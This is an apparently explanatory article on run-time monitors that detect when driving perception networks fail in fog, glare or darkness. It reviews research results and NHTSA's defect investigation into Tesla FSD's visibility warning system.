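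GradNorm detected fog and raindrops almost perfectly but did no better than chance on inserted objects, probably because weather changes the whole image, while an inserted object changes only a small part of it. The foundation-model detector did well on both. Some of the older methods were close to chance throughout.

Results on real weather were more uneven. Keser and colleagues used ACDC and included its clear images in the reference set, so the detector could not succeed just by recognising a different camera. They set the threshold so that 5% of familiar images caused an alarm. The best detector missed 2% of the images taken at night, 4% in snow, 8% in fog and 35% in rain. It also missed 16% of the images with real obstacles and 36% of those with light artificial fog. A 5% false alarm rate is five times the level that Cheng rejects, and lowering it would make the detector miss more images.

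*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* uses only images with strong, clearly visible weather in its real-image tests, and warns that real images taken in different weather also differ in scene and camera. A detector that does well on dense fog may still miss the early stage of fog, when a warning would be most useful.

How easily a change can be detected is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) measured how much driving accuracy fell when networks were tested in conditions they had not trained in. Accuracy fell by 10.3% when animals replaced cars, by 6.9% when the weather changed from dry to rainy, and by 67.4% when the time changed from night to day. Cameras record more detail by day, so this last loss came from a lack of daytime training rather than a degraded image, which supports flagging unfamiliar conditions. But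 an alarm that treated all three changes alike would often interrupt a car that could have continued.

Keser and colleagues also tested whether their score predicts errors. They took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, ran them on images from Indian roads and discarded the least familiar images. One network scored 43.6% on all the images, 46.9% on the more familiar half and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. Unfamiliarity was therefore related to error, but discarding three quarters of the images gained less than 6 points. At the 5% threshold, the same detector would have flagged nearly every Indian image, including all of the most familiar quarter.

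## Predicting errors and cross-checking outputs

An unfamiliar image is only indirect evidence of an error. Some researchers therefore train a second network on the first network's past mistakes. Others look for contradictions between outputs that should agree, which requires no record of past failures.

### Learning from disagreements with human drivers

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, started with a network that predicts a car's speed and steering-wheel angle from recent camera frames. They counted a prediction as a failure if it differed too much from what the human driver did at that moment:

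g = 1 if |A − A′| ≥ T_a or |S − S′| ≥ T_s, and 0 otherwise

Here A and S are the driver's steering angle and speed, A′ and S′ are the network's predictions, and T_a and T_s are the largest differences allowed. Suppose the limits are 10° and 5 km/h. If the driver steers 12° at 48 km/h and the network predicts 5° and 42 km/h, the 7° difference in angle is within its limit but the 6 km/h difference in speed is not, so this is a failure. The monitor learns to predict whether at least one failure will occur within the next two seconds.

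The data came from about 150,000 short driving sequences in Switzerland. The researchers trained the driving network on one third and the monitor on another, and tested both on the remaining third. They needed separate data for the monitor because a network makes unusually few errors on its own training images.

In the test, a human took over in the scenes that the monitor rated most hazardous. Hecker and colleagues compared this with handing over at regular intervals for the same share of driving time. With the human driving 25% of the time, they report a safety gain of 154% for the loosest definition of failure and 19% for the strictest. These percentages probably compare the failures that remain, because the gain reaches 350% when the human drives 40% of the time. Regular handovers already avoid about 40% of failures at that point, so avoiding every failure would be a gain of only 150%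 if the percentages compared failures avoided. If they do compare remaining failures, the monitor's handovers would leave about 30% of failures under the loosest definition when the human drives 25% of the time, while regular ones would leave 75%. The monitor also did better than Monte Carlo dropout.

But a difference from the human driver is not always dangerous. The driving network was not given a route, so it often "failed" at junctions because it could not predict which way the driver would turn. Hecker and colleagues expected bad weather and low sun to cause failures, but they report no results for either.

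### Predicting an object detector's accuracy

In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) applied the same idea to object detection. They ran a trained detector on labelled images it had not been trained on, calculated its mAP for each image, and marked the lowest-scoring images as failures. They then trained a small classifier to recognise such images from the detector's internal activations.

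The classifier uses the last layer of the detector's visual feature extractor. Each channel of this layer is a grid showing how strongly one feature appears in each part of the image. The monitor reduces every grid to its mean, maximum and standard deviation. For a grid with the values 0, 0, 0 and 8, these are 2, 8 and about 3.5. The maximum preserves a strong response in one small area, which the mean would dilute.

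The table shows how well the monitor separated failures from other images. KITTI contains daytime images from in and around Karlsruhe, while BDD100K also includes images taken at night and in rain and snow. The detector had two versions, with 18 and 50 layers.

| Detector and monitor trained on | Tested on | AUROC, 18 layers | AUROC, 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 0.902 | 0.846 |
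| KITTI | BDD100K | 0.856 | 0.825 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | 0.820 | 0.795 |
| BDD100K | KITTI | 0.696 | 0.587 |

On the dataset it was trained on, the monitor did much better than the detector's average confidence, which had an AUROC between 0.32 and 0.67. A monitor trained on KITTI's daytime images still worked fairly well on the more varied BDD100K, but one trained on BDD100K did much worse on KITTI, even though the weather there is easier. A new camera or location may therefore reduce the monitor's accuracy as much as new weather does.

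Rahman and colleagues also report that the monitor caught a larger share of failures on a new dataset. For the 50-layer detector trained on BDD100K, the share rose from 52.4% on BDD100K to 81.4% on KITTI. However, with an AUROC of only 0.587, a monitor that catches 81.4% of failures must have a false alarm rate of at least 28%, which makes the increase less impressive.

A detector's mAP can change sharply between neighbouring frames even if the scene hardly changes, which could cause unnecessary alarms. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) therefore predicts the mAP over ten frames at a time and raises an alarm when the prediction is below 0.4. The monitor uses values from many of the detector's layers. The detector was trained on one dataset and the monitor on a second, and both were tested on a third.

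At a false alarm rate of 5%, the monitor caught between 88% and 95% of the poor windows, depending on the detector and datasets. A version that used only the last layer caught between 23% and 71%. The monitor added about 3 milliseconds to the detector's running time of 28 milliseconds. Some of the reported figures contradict each other. In one setting, the monitor catches 95.3% of poor windows at a false alarm rate of 5%, but the reported false alarm rate for catching 95% is 10.9%. The training images included artificial fog, rain and snow, but there are no separate results for any of them.

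### Giving credit for unlabelled pixels

Ordinary scores give a segmentation network no credit for leaving an unreadable pixel unlabelled, so it might as well guess. Sakaridis and colleagues proposed a score that does give credit, the uncertainty-aware intersection over union (UIoU). It lets the network decline to label a pixel when its highest class probability is below a threshold. A pixel counts as unreadable if annotators needed the matching daytime image to label it. For each class, the score is

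UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

Here TP, FP and FN count correct, false and missed pixels of the class, not alarms. Of the pixels that the network declined to label, TI counts the unreadable ones and FI counts the readable ones.

Suppose a pedestrian covers 100 pixels, 40 of them too dark for people to read. The network labels the 60 readable pixels correctly.

- If it labels the 40 dark pixels as road, the score for the pedestrian class is 60 / 100, or 60%.
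- If it declines to label the dark pixels, the score is (60 + 40) / 100, or 100%.
- If it declines to label all 100 pixels, the score is 40 / 100, or 40%.

A network therefore can't get a good score by leaving everything unlabeled. The score can help developers choose a network whose confidence drops where the image is unreadable. A run-time monitor can then use that confidence. One limitation is that people decide what counts as unreadable, but a network may be able to use faint differences in brightness that people can't see.

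### Rules that explain which conditions cause errors

None of these scores tells an engineer which conditions make the detector unreliable. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* tries to do this with fuzzy rules, which can apply to an image partly rather than fully or not at all. Each rule describes a group of similar conditions around a typical example. How far an image belongs to the group is

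μ = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

Here, o is a list of the image's conditions, p is the same list for the typical example, and σ measures how spread out the group is. An image identical to the example has a membership of 1, and one at a distance of σ has a membership of 0.5. The conditions include labels for weather, road type and time of day, along with measured brightness, contrast and blur.

One study recorded whether a YOLOv5 detector missed any objects in each of 6,127 images from BDD100K. Software sorted the images into ten groups and linked two of them to errors: dark, low-contrast city streets on clear nights, and certain city streets under an overcast daytime sky. Engineers could read the rules that define these groups and exclude both from the operational design domain. The rules show that errors were common in these conditions but not why. The overcast streets, for example, might have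 had more traffic.

The same rules performed poorly as a run-time monitor. On new images inside the remaining domain, the monitor raised a correct alarm on 1.75% of images and a false one on 1.4%, and it missed an error on 39.7%. It therefore caught only about 4% of the errors, and none of those the researchers classed as hazardous. It had few false alarms because it rarely raised any alarm. According to the paper's abstract, the monitor increased safety more than other monitors did, but it has the lowest safety gain of the five in the paper's tables. The researchers argue that little safety was left to gain after they excluded the unreliable conditions, but the detector still missed objects in about 40% of the remaining images.

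### Weather missing from the training failures

An error predictor learns which patterns preceded errors in its training data. Weather absent from that data could cause errors through other patterns, or change the detector's internal values so much that the prediction becomes meaningless. None of these studies tested this by leaving one kind of weather out of the training data. The closest evidence comes from Rahman and colleagues' per-frame test, where AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.21 when the dataset changed.

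Even when developers know about a condition, they may have too few failures to train a monitor. For instance, if a detector fails on a fifth of BDD100K's 15 foggy twilight images, the monitor has three examples to learn from. Developers can create thousands more with artificial fog, but a monitor trained on those may not work in real fog.

A car that drives the same route every day can also learn from its earlier drives. The survey by Rahman and colleagues describes work by Gurau and colleagues, who used past drives through a place to predict how well a pedestrian detector would perform there. The robot could drive itself only where the predicted performance was good enough. This could suit a shuttle bus, but at the first snowfall the bus would have no earlier drives in snow to learn from.

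### Contradictions between outputs

A consistency check compares outputs that should agree. For example, if a network identifies an object as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, a check can require a probability above 0.6 for the same object in the next five frames. With two cameras side by side, software can calculate where an object detected in one camera's image should appear in the other's and check whether it was detected there too. Another method uses lidar to find the road edges and compares them with the road area the segmentation network marked.

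These checks can detect failures in any weather that makes the outputs disagree, but they miss an error that appears in all of the outputs. For example, if the detector misses a pedestrian in every frame from both cameras, the outputs still agree and the checks don't flag the error.

### Diagnostic graphs

One failed check usually isn't enough to identify which output is wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) therefore combines many checks in a diagnostic graph, which connects each check to the failures that could explain its result.

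The deterministic version looks for the smallest set of failures that explains all the failed tests. For example, a car might run these tests by comparing its camera, lidar and radar in pairs.

| Actual situation | Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three detect the car ahead | Pass | Pass | Pass | No failure |
| Only the camera misses it | Fail | Fail | Pass | Camera |
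| Camera and lidar both miss it | Pass | Fail | Fail | Radar |

In the last case, the method identifies the only correct sensor as faulty. Antonante and colleagues use a mathematical result that limits how many failures such a system is guaranteed to identify. If each test compares two of N possible failures and may pass when both are present, the limit is at most (N − 1) / 2. With one possible failure per sensor, three sensors can therefore identify one failure, but two can identify none because a disagreement does not show which sensor is right.

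Real tests sometimes give the wrong result, so the probabilistic version estimates how often this happens. The probability that a test passes is

P(pass) = Π (1 − d_i) · Π (1 − a_i)

The first product covers the failures that are present, and d_i is the probability that the test detects failure i. The second product covers those that are absent, and a_i is the probability of a false alarm. For example, if d is 0.9 and a is 0.02 for both camera and lidar, the test passes with a probability of 0.1 × 0.98, or about 10%, when only the camera fails. The software uses all the test results and how common each failure is to find the most probable set of failures.

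The learned version uses a graph neural network, which passes information between connected tests and possible failures. It learns from labelled examples to identify failures.

### Tests on Baidu's Apollo

Antonante and colleagues tested all three versions in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo produces separate lists of obstacles from the camera, lidar and radar, and then a combined list. Every 0.3 seconds, 18 tests compared the number, positions and classes of obstacles in each pair of lists. The ten scenarios included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck and an overturned truck in the lane, at different times of day and in different weather.

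The table compares the three versions with two simple rules for deciding what has failed. "Any failure" means deciding only whether something is wrong.

| Method | Accuracy, which failures | Accuracy, any failure |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Learned (best of four on which failures) | 92.8% | 76.7% |
| Deterministic | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Blame the less reliable sensor | 92.4% | 89.1% |
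| Blame both sensors | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The probabilistic version's overall accuracy was 93.3%. The paper's text gives 96.7%, but that figure covers only the obstacle lists and leaves out the modules that produce them. Even the lower figure overstates how well the method detects failures, because a method can score well by correctly reporting that most failures are absent. The probabilistic version missed a third of the failures (67% recall), and 85% of those it reported were real.

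The right-hand column matters more for an alarm. Raising an alarm whenever any test failed was more accurate than the probabilistic version, which sometimes dismissed a failed test as a false alarm. Antonante and colleagues conclude that a simple rule is enough to detect that something is wrong. The more complex versions are useful when the car has to decide which sensor to ignore. The probabilistic version took less than a millisecond, so computing time is not an obstacle. But the test set contained only 165 samples and came from the same scenarios as the training data, so the results may be worse in new situations.

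In one additional scenario, which was new to the monitor, a deer crossed the road, and the radar detected it but the camera did not. The alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 seconds to brake to a stop. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view. Neither the camera nor the lidar detected it, so the alarm stopped until the radar picked up the deer again. A monitor could avoid such a gap by taking into account that obstacles rarely vanish in the middle of the road.

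The researchers repeated the scenario ten times in sun, twilight, darkness, fog and rain. The average warning time was 7.54 seconds, and there were no false alarms. However, every run contained a real failure, so these runs give little evidence of how often the monitor would raise an alarm on an ordinary drive.

### Failures with a common cause

The deer went undetected because two sensors missed it at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure if a single cause affects both sensors. Fog and darkness are examples of such causes because they degrade every camera on the car at the same time.

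Suppose each of two cameras misses a pedestrian 1% of the time in clear air and 50% of the time in dense fog, and the car spends 5% of its time in such fog. Each camera then misses about 3.5% of pedestrians overall. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian about 0.12% of the time. The actual figure is

0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.5² ≈ 1.26%

This is more than ten times as high, and nearly all of these double misses happen in fog. The calculation still assumes that the two cameras err independently in fog, but a pedestrian too faint for one is probably too faint for the other, which would make the true figure even higher.

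The formula for a probabilistic test does not account for this. With the earlier values, the probability of a pass falls from about 10% when only the camera fails to 1% when both sensors fail. Under the formula, a double failure is therefore easier to detect, but two sensors that miss the same pedestrian agree perfectly. Antonante and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison can pass when both detectors miss the same obstacle, and their framework allows other formulas. A developer could use one with a separate probability for double failures, but would need enough recordings of such failures to estimate it.

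Different types of sensor can also fail for the same reason. The camera and the lidar may both have missed the deer because their networks had trained on few or no deer. Ensembles have the same weakness when all their networks train on the same images.

### The dispute over radar and lidar

The main argument for using radar as an independent check is that it works in fog and complete darkness. Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so fog hardly weakens them, and it supplies its own signal, so it needs no outside light. Lidar also works in the dark, but fog affects it much more, weakening its light on the way to the object and again on the way back. In the earlier fog example, 14% of an object's light reached a camera 50 metres away. If fog weakens laser light equally, only about 2% of a lidar pulse would survive the round trip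 to an object at that distance.

The most common objection is that the sensors may contradict each other, an argument Tesla has used to defend removing radar from its cars. If the camera shows an empty road and the radar reports an obstacle, the car either ignores a possible danger or risks braking unnecessarily. Radar is prone to such false reports because it locates objects less precisely than a camera and can mistake a bridge or a metal sign for a stopped car. The limit for diagnostic graphs supports part of this objection, since a monitor with only two sensors cannot determine which one is wrong. But it doesn't always need to identify the faulty sensor, because a disagreement in fog is already a good reason to slow down. A car without a second type of sensor would not detect the problem.

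Another objection is that combining sensors can spread an error instead of correcting it. Tao and colleagues point out that many systems weight each sensor by the content of its data, not by whether the sensor is working properly. A water droplet on the lens can then distort the combined picture. Switching off the whole camera would prevent this but would also discard its clear view of the lane and traffic lights. Dirt can also block part of a lidar's view, and dust can create false echoes. The objection is a good argument against trusting every sensor equally, but it does not apply to a monitor that keeps the sensors' outputs separate and compares them.

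Cost is a stronger objection, because each additional sensor adds hardware and calibration that the manufacturer has to pay for in every car, along with another part that can fail. Radar is the stronger candidate for a fog monitor because fog affects it least, although ice or wet snow on its cover can block it.

The evidence for either side is limited because the results from Antonante and colleagues and from Tao and colleagues both come from simulators, and a real radar may detect a deer less reliably than a simulated radar does. To measure the benefit, a manufacturer would need to record how often the camera and radar miss the same object in real fog, and how often they disagree when the road is clear.

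## Tesla's visibility warning system and the US defect investigation

Most of the monitors described so far ran in simulators or on recorded images. Tesla has put one in cars on public roads, where it is meant to warn the driver when poor visibility degrades the camera images. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating whether it does so in time. NHTSA has not ruled that the cars are defective. Its public documents describe nine crashes and the evidence it wants from Tesla, but they give no miss rate or false alarm rate for the monitor.

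### A camera-only system and its monitor

The monitor is part of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first phase of the investigation, states that FSD uses only cameras and software to detect the road, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signals. Tesla's cars also had radar until the company began to drop it in mid-2021, a decision at the centre of the sensor dispute described earlier. At that time, Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

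How this system works is not public. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, names two updates, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and requests the training images and classification thresholds for both. This suggests trained classifiers that compare a score with an alarm threshold, as many published glare and soiling detectors do. But NHTSA also asks how the system identifies an obstructed view, and gives confidence scores and sensor checks as examples, so the system might assess the image, the driving network's output or both.

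### From a fatal crash to an engineering analysis

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian in reduced visibility. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, from CarComplaints.com, identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y. Tesla reported the crash seven months later, on 27 June 2024, under a standing order on reporting certain driver-assistance crashes. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the monitor. NHTSA refers to updates that Tesla made in response to known crashes, but doesn't state that this crash prompted this one. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

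NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 with a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. Its opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. The document that opened this phase, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), states that the agency will also analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

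The larger vehicle count is an estimate of how many cars have FSD, and it now includes newer models, so it is not evidence of a more widespread fault.

The focus of the investigation also narrowed. In 2024, NHTSA described the problem as a failure of the system's engineering controls to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility, which could cover any bad response by the car, such as driving too fast in fog. By March 2026, the agency described it as a failure of the degradation detection system, the run-time monitor, to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

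### What NHTSA has found so far

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the monitor had failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or had alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Both are misses if an alarm must come in time to be useful, but they may need different remedies. More training images of dust may help a monitor that fails to detect it, while late detection may require a lower threshold or less averaging over time.

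Tesla's answers also revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, where the system again either did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver in time to react. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's wording does not make clear whether these crashes are among the nine. A check for objects that vanish between frames could in principle catch a lost vehicle, but not one that the network never detected.

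Tesla analysed the nine crashes itself and estimated that its update "may have affected" three of them if it had been installed. Those three crashes might still have happened, for example if the update had produced an earlier alert but the driver had still reacted too late. NHTSA says its concern covers the monitor both as first released and as later updated.

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting of crashes during parts of the period.

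The count also depends on the definition of a relevant crash. The definition in NHTSA's first letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), included reduced visibility that the car had detected or that consumers had alleged. The 2026 definition adds conditions identified in assessments after the crash. The addition matters because a monitor's own records are least likely to show the crashes in which it failed to detect anything.

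NHTSA also changed how recently FSD must have been engaged before a crash, from within 30 seconds to within 15. A crash 20 seconds after the driver switched FSD off would meet only the first definition.

Even a complete list of crashes would not be enough to calculate a miss rate, because the investigation started from crashes and doesn't include drives on which the monitor gave an early warning and the driver took over. There is some evidence that such warnings occur. In October 2024, a writer for the electric-vehicle news site Electrek reported having trouble with FSD in fog several times, but usually with an alert about bad weather. This is one driver's experience, and it doesn't show how often the alert came early enough.

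### How much warning a driver needs

An alert "immediately before the crash" is of little use at motorway speed. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle hidden by fog. If v is the speed, t the driver's reaction time and a the braking deceleration, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / (2a)

At 30 metres per second, with an assumed reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the car travels 45 metres before the brakes take effect and another 64 metres while braking, or about 109 metres in total. It would cover that distance in 3.6 seconds at its original speed, so the alert has to come at least that long before the car would reach the obstacle. SelfOracle's test credited an alarm only if it came more than four seconds before a failure, which would just meet this requirement.

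The table shows what happens with less warning.

| Alert before the car would reach the obstacle | Distance left when braking starts | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | None | 108 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 15 m | 95 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 45 m | 59 km/h |
| 3.6 seconds | 64 m | The car just stops in time |

An alert two seconds before a collision reduces the impact speed by only 13 km/h, because the driver spends most of that time reacting. Better brakes would not lower it much further.

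If the vehicle ahead is travelling at a steady 20 metres per second, the car behind only has to slow by 10 metres per second to avoid hitting it. With the same reaction time and braking, it needs a gap of about 22 metres. The alarm should still be based on the stationary case, because FSD can't detect what the fog hides.

If the object detector needs 20% of an object's clear-air contrast, as in the earlier fog example, it can detect a vehicle 109 metres away only if visibility by the 5% standard is at least about 203 metres. Many drivers would not consider fog thick at 203 metres of visibility, so an alarm that sounds only when the road looks dangerous to a person would come too late at this speed.

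All of this assumes the driver is ready to brake. A driver who has to look up from a phone, work out what is wrong and find the pedal takes longer, and each extra second adds 30 metres. If takeover takes 3 seconds, the car needs 154 metres to stop and the alert has to come 5.1 seconds ahead. If it takes 5 seconds, those figures rise to 214 metres and 7.1 seconds. These takeover times are assumptions too. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its research and test data on how fast drivers react when they have to intervene, and for the criteria it used to recruit participants for those studies. The recruitment criteria matter because employees or trained test drivers may react faster than ordinary owners.

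The agency also wants to know where drivers may place their hands and what else they may do while FSD is engaged. The public statements it lists include a reply on X in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said drivers could text while using a recent version of FSD, depending on the surrounding traffic. Musk also shared a video of a driver making espresso with the seat leaned back and the steering wheel out of reach. A warning system designed around a 1.5-second reaction would not protect a driver in that position.

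Habit may have a similar effect without any encouragement. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) points to automation complacency, in which drivers become less vigilant when a system handles routine driving smoothly. The article describes a crash on 13 October 2026 in which a Tesla hit a parked police car at a closed-off accident scene in California. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active, and nothing so far shows that poor visibility contributed.

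The car could depend less on the driver by slowing down as soon as the monitor raises an alarm. For the driver with the 3-second takeover time, a gentle deceleration of 2 m/s² means the car covers 81 metres instead of 90 before the driver takes over, and slows to 24 metres per second. Full braking then takes 41 metres, so the total stopping distance falls from 154 to 122 metres. However, every false alarm would also slow the car, which can surprise the driver behind.

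The car's response to a visibility alert matters more if nobody can take over. The Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026) that the investigation escalated just as Musk was preparing to launch a car without a steering wheel or pedals. In such a car, an on-screen alert doesn't improve safety unless the car also responds to it.

### From a red alert with a chime to a silent yellow one

An early alert doesn't help if the driver doesn't notice it. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla tested how the change affected safety and drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene. The public documents don't show whether Tesla made the change before or after it began work on the update in June 2024.

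There is a reasonable case for a quieter alert. If the monitor often reacts to mild haze or a brief flash of sun, a red warning with a chime would annoy drivers, and they might learn to ignore it. Yellow also suits a condition that calls for more attention but not an immediate takeover. But a silent alert works only if the driver looks at the screen. A driver squinting into a low sun should be looking at the road, and a driver looking at a phone would miss the alert. A designer could use a silent yellow alert for slight degradation and a red one with a chime when the stopping distance exceeds the distance at which the system can detect a vehicle.

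NHTSA has requested crash data that would distinguish these possibilities. For each crash, the agency asks how many poor-visibility alerts the car issued during that drive, broken down into visual alerts, visual alerts with sound, and alerts that the driver does not receive. If a car logged an alert of the third kind ten seconds before a crash, the monitor worked but the interface failed, and retraining the monitor would not fix the problem.

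The agency also asks for each alert's font size, volume, location and duration, whether the driver can swipe it away, and the confidence value that triggers it.

### The evidence NHTSA requested

The letter of 2 July 2026 contains 24 requests. Several of them ask for the same quantities that researchers use to evaluate monitors.

| Information requested | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Counts of true and false positives and negatives | Recall, false alarm rate and precision |
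| Alarm thresholds, with dates and reasons for changes | Whether Tesla accepted more misses to get fewer false alarms |
| Number of fog, glare and dust examples used in training and testing | How well the data cover the conditions in the crashes |
| Time from when an obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it | Detection delay |
| Time from the last visibility alert to the crash | Warning time |
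| Greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in fog, smoke and glare | Whether the car could stop within that distance |

For the two Vision Failsafe updates, NHTSA also wants ten randomly selected training examples of each condition that triggers the monitor. Random selection prevents a manufacturer from picking the clearest cases. Ten examples per condition can reveal an obvious labelling problem, such as haze labelled as clear air, but are too few to measure how common such errors are.

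In its request about delays, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise the condition, decide whether FSD should stay engaged, alert the driver, and finally disengage. Even short delays at each step may add up. The total is measured from when the obstruction first comes into view, rather than from when it covers the road around the car. This is a strict standard for a fog bank, which may be visible from far away while the image is still mostly clear.

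The counts of correct and false alarms will be hard to interpret without knowing what Tesla counts as a "true positive". It could be an alarm on an image that contains fog, or an alarm at a moment when FSD failed to detect something. For example, if Tesla tested the monitor on 1,000 foggy images and it raised an alarm on 900 of them, its recall as a fog detector would be 90%. But if FSD missed a vehicle in 100 of those images and the monitor raised an alarm on only 60 of these, its recall of actual failures would be 60%. NHTSA asks for the counts but doesn't specify which definition to use. Its requests about individual crashes would partly fill this gap, because they cover video, the car's planned path and what the screen would have displayed.

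NHTSA's request about false slowdowns may be the most revealing. It asks for details of every change since 1 April 2023 that was intended to reduce false detections in reduced visibility and the unnecessary braking they caused, along with any tradeoffs, such as more missed detections. For example, a higher threshold might cut false slowdowns from ten to two per 1,000 hours of driving while reducing recall from 90% to 70%. Drivers would notice the smoother ride at once, but because failures are rare, they probably wouldn't notice that the monitor now missed three times as many.

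Tesla's internal documents often use "regressions" as a measure of performance, and NHTSA asks how the company defines the term. In software development, a regression usually means that something works worse after an update. The agency also requests any reduced-visibility tests from before and after Tesla switched to cameras alone in 2021, and any comparisons between versions. These results would be the most direct evidence of how removing radar affected performance in fog or glare.

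During the first phase, Tesla submitted an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA now wants the communications, test records and data behind it. The agency believes the document is relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly contains analysis showing that radar catches situations that cameras miss. That is plausible, but the contents are not public, and the title might instead refer to a few examples or to a view that Tesla later rejected.

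### Darkness and rain that the car can clear

The investigation covers only some kinds of poor visibility. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear", such as airborne particles or light sources that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. It adds in a footnote that a car may be able to clear general rain with its wipers and darkness with its headlights, so ordinary night driving is outside the definition.

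This boundary is practical for a legal investigation because it keeps the case focused on a few conditions and leaves out the many night-time crashes in which darkness was incidental. But headlights don't restore daytime conditions, and night was the hardest condition for the networks tested on ACDC's real images.

Musk has acknowledged on X that small animals on dark roads are a particular challenge for the cameras, according to *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* from the Swedish news site Dagens PS. If the cameras missed an animal on a clear night and the car crashed, the crash would probably not count in the investigation, even if the monitor had raised no alarm.

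At sunset, a low sun that blinds the camera falls within the definition, but the gradual loss of light afterwards mostly does not. According to the footnote, exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera. This leaves some doubt about moderate glare, because whether the car can clear it depends on how well the exposure adjusts.

Condensation may be another borderline case. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* claims that the monitor sometimes fails to detect moisture that forms between a camera's lens and its outer cover in cold or humid weather, though it gives no test results. The car's wipers could not remove this moisture, but it is inside the camera housing rather than in the air ahead. Condensation could still be covered, because NHTSA's definition gives airborne particles and light sources only as examples.

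### Tesla's position

According to NHTSA's summary of an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla announced what it called a breakthrough, "direct photon-counting", and said it eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description, the test results and a list of the cars that have it.

Every camera pixel already counts photons in a sense, so the claim depends on what the software does with the counts. The network may receive the sensor's raw values instead of a processed image, which could help considerably with scenes that are partly very bright. In the earlier example of a dark hedge and a darker coat under a bright sky, an image with 256 brightness levels recorded both as level 0. A sensor with 4,096 levels would record them as about 4 and 2, so a network could in principle tell them apart, although noise might still hide the difference.

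Raw pixel values would not restore detail where a pixel has reached its maximum, or light lost to fog. If the method works as Tesla claims, it addresses glare but not necessarily the fog and dust in the other crashes.

An improved camera system could also affect the monitor. If FSD can handle more glare than before, Tesla can justify a higher alarm threshold, because many of the old alarms would now be false. But if the improvement is smaller than Tesla believes, the higher threshold makes the monitor miss more failures. NHTSA has asked whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds because of photon counting, and whether the new method would have improved detection in each of the crashes.

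Other public claims are broader. Tesla wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post with a video that said FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA lists both statements among 15 examples and asks whether each is consistent with what the system can do in testing or on the road, and whether each implies more capability than the system has. Tesla's website states that FSD requires active supervision, but one of the examples is a page where this appears in a footnote below the words "Drives for You".

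Tesla's main evidence for safety is its crash statistics. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports that cars with FSD engaged travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per major collision in North America, compared with Tesla's estimate of about 699,000 miles for the average US driver. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features are a fairer comparison, and they travelled about 2.1 million miles per major collision. They therefore had 2.4 to 2.7 times as many major collisions per mile as cars with FSD engaged. Drivers may use FSD more on easy roads, which would make it look safer than it is.

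It is also hard to tell from these averages how FSD performs in fog or glare. Suppose FSD has 20 major collisions in 100 million miles, or one every 5 million. If five of those collisions happened in one million miles of dense fog or strong glare, the rate in those conditions would be one every 200,000 miles, compared with one every 6.6 million in the other 99 million miles. FSD would be 33 times as likely to crash in poor visibility, yet its overall record would still be more than twice as good as that of the manually driven Teslas. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage in fog or glare, so its data may not be enough to calculate a separate rate either.

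### Tesla's replies

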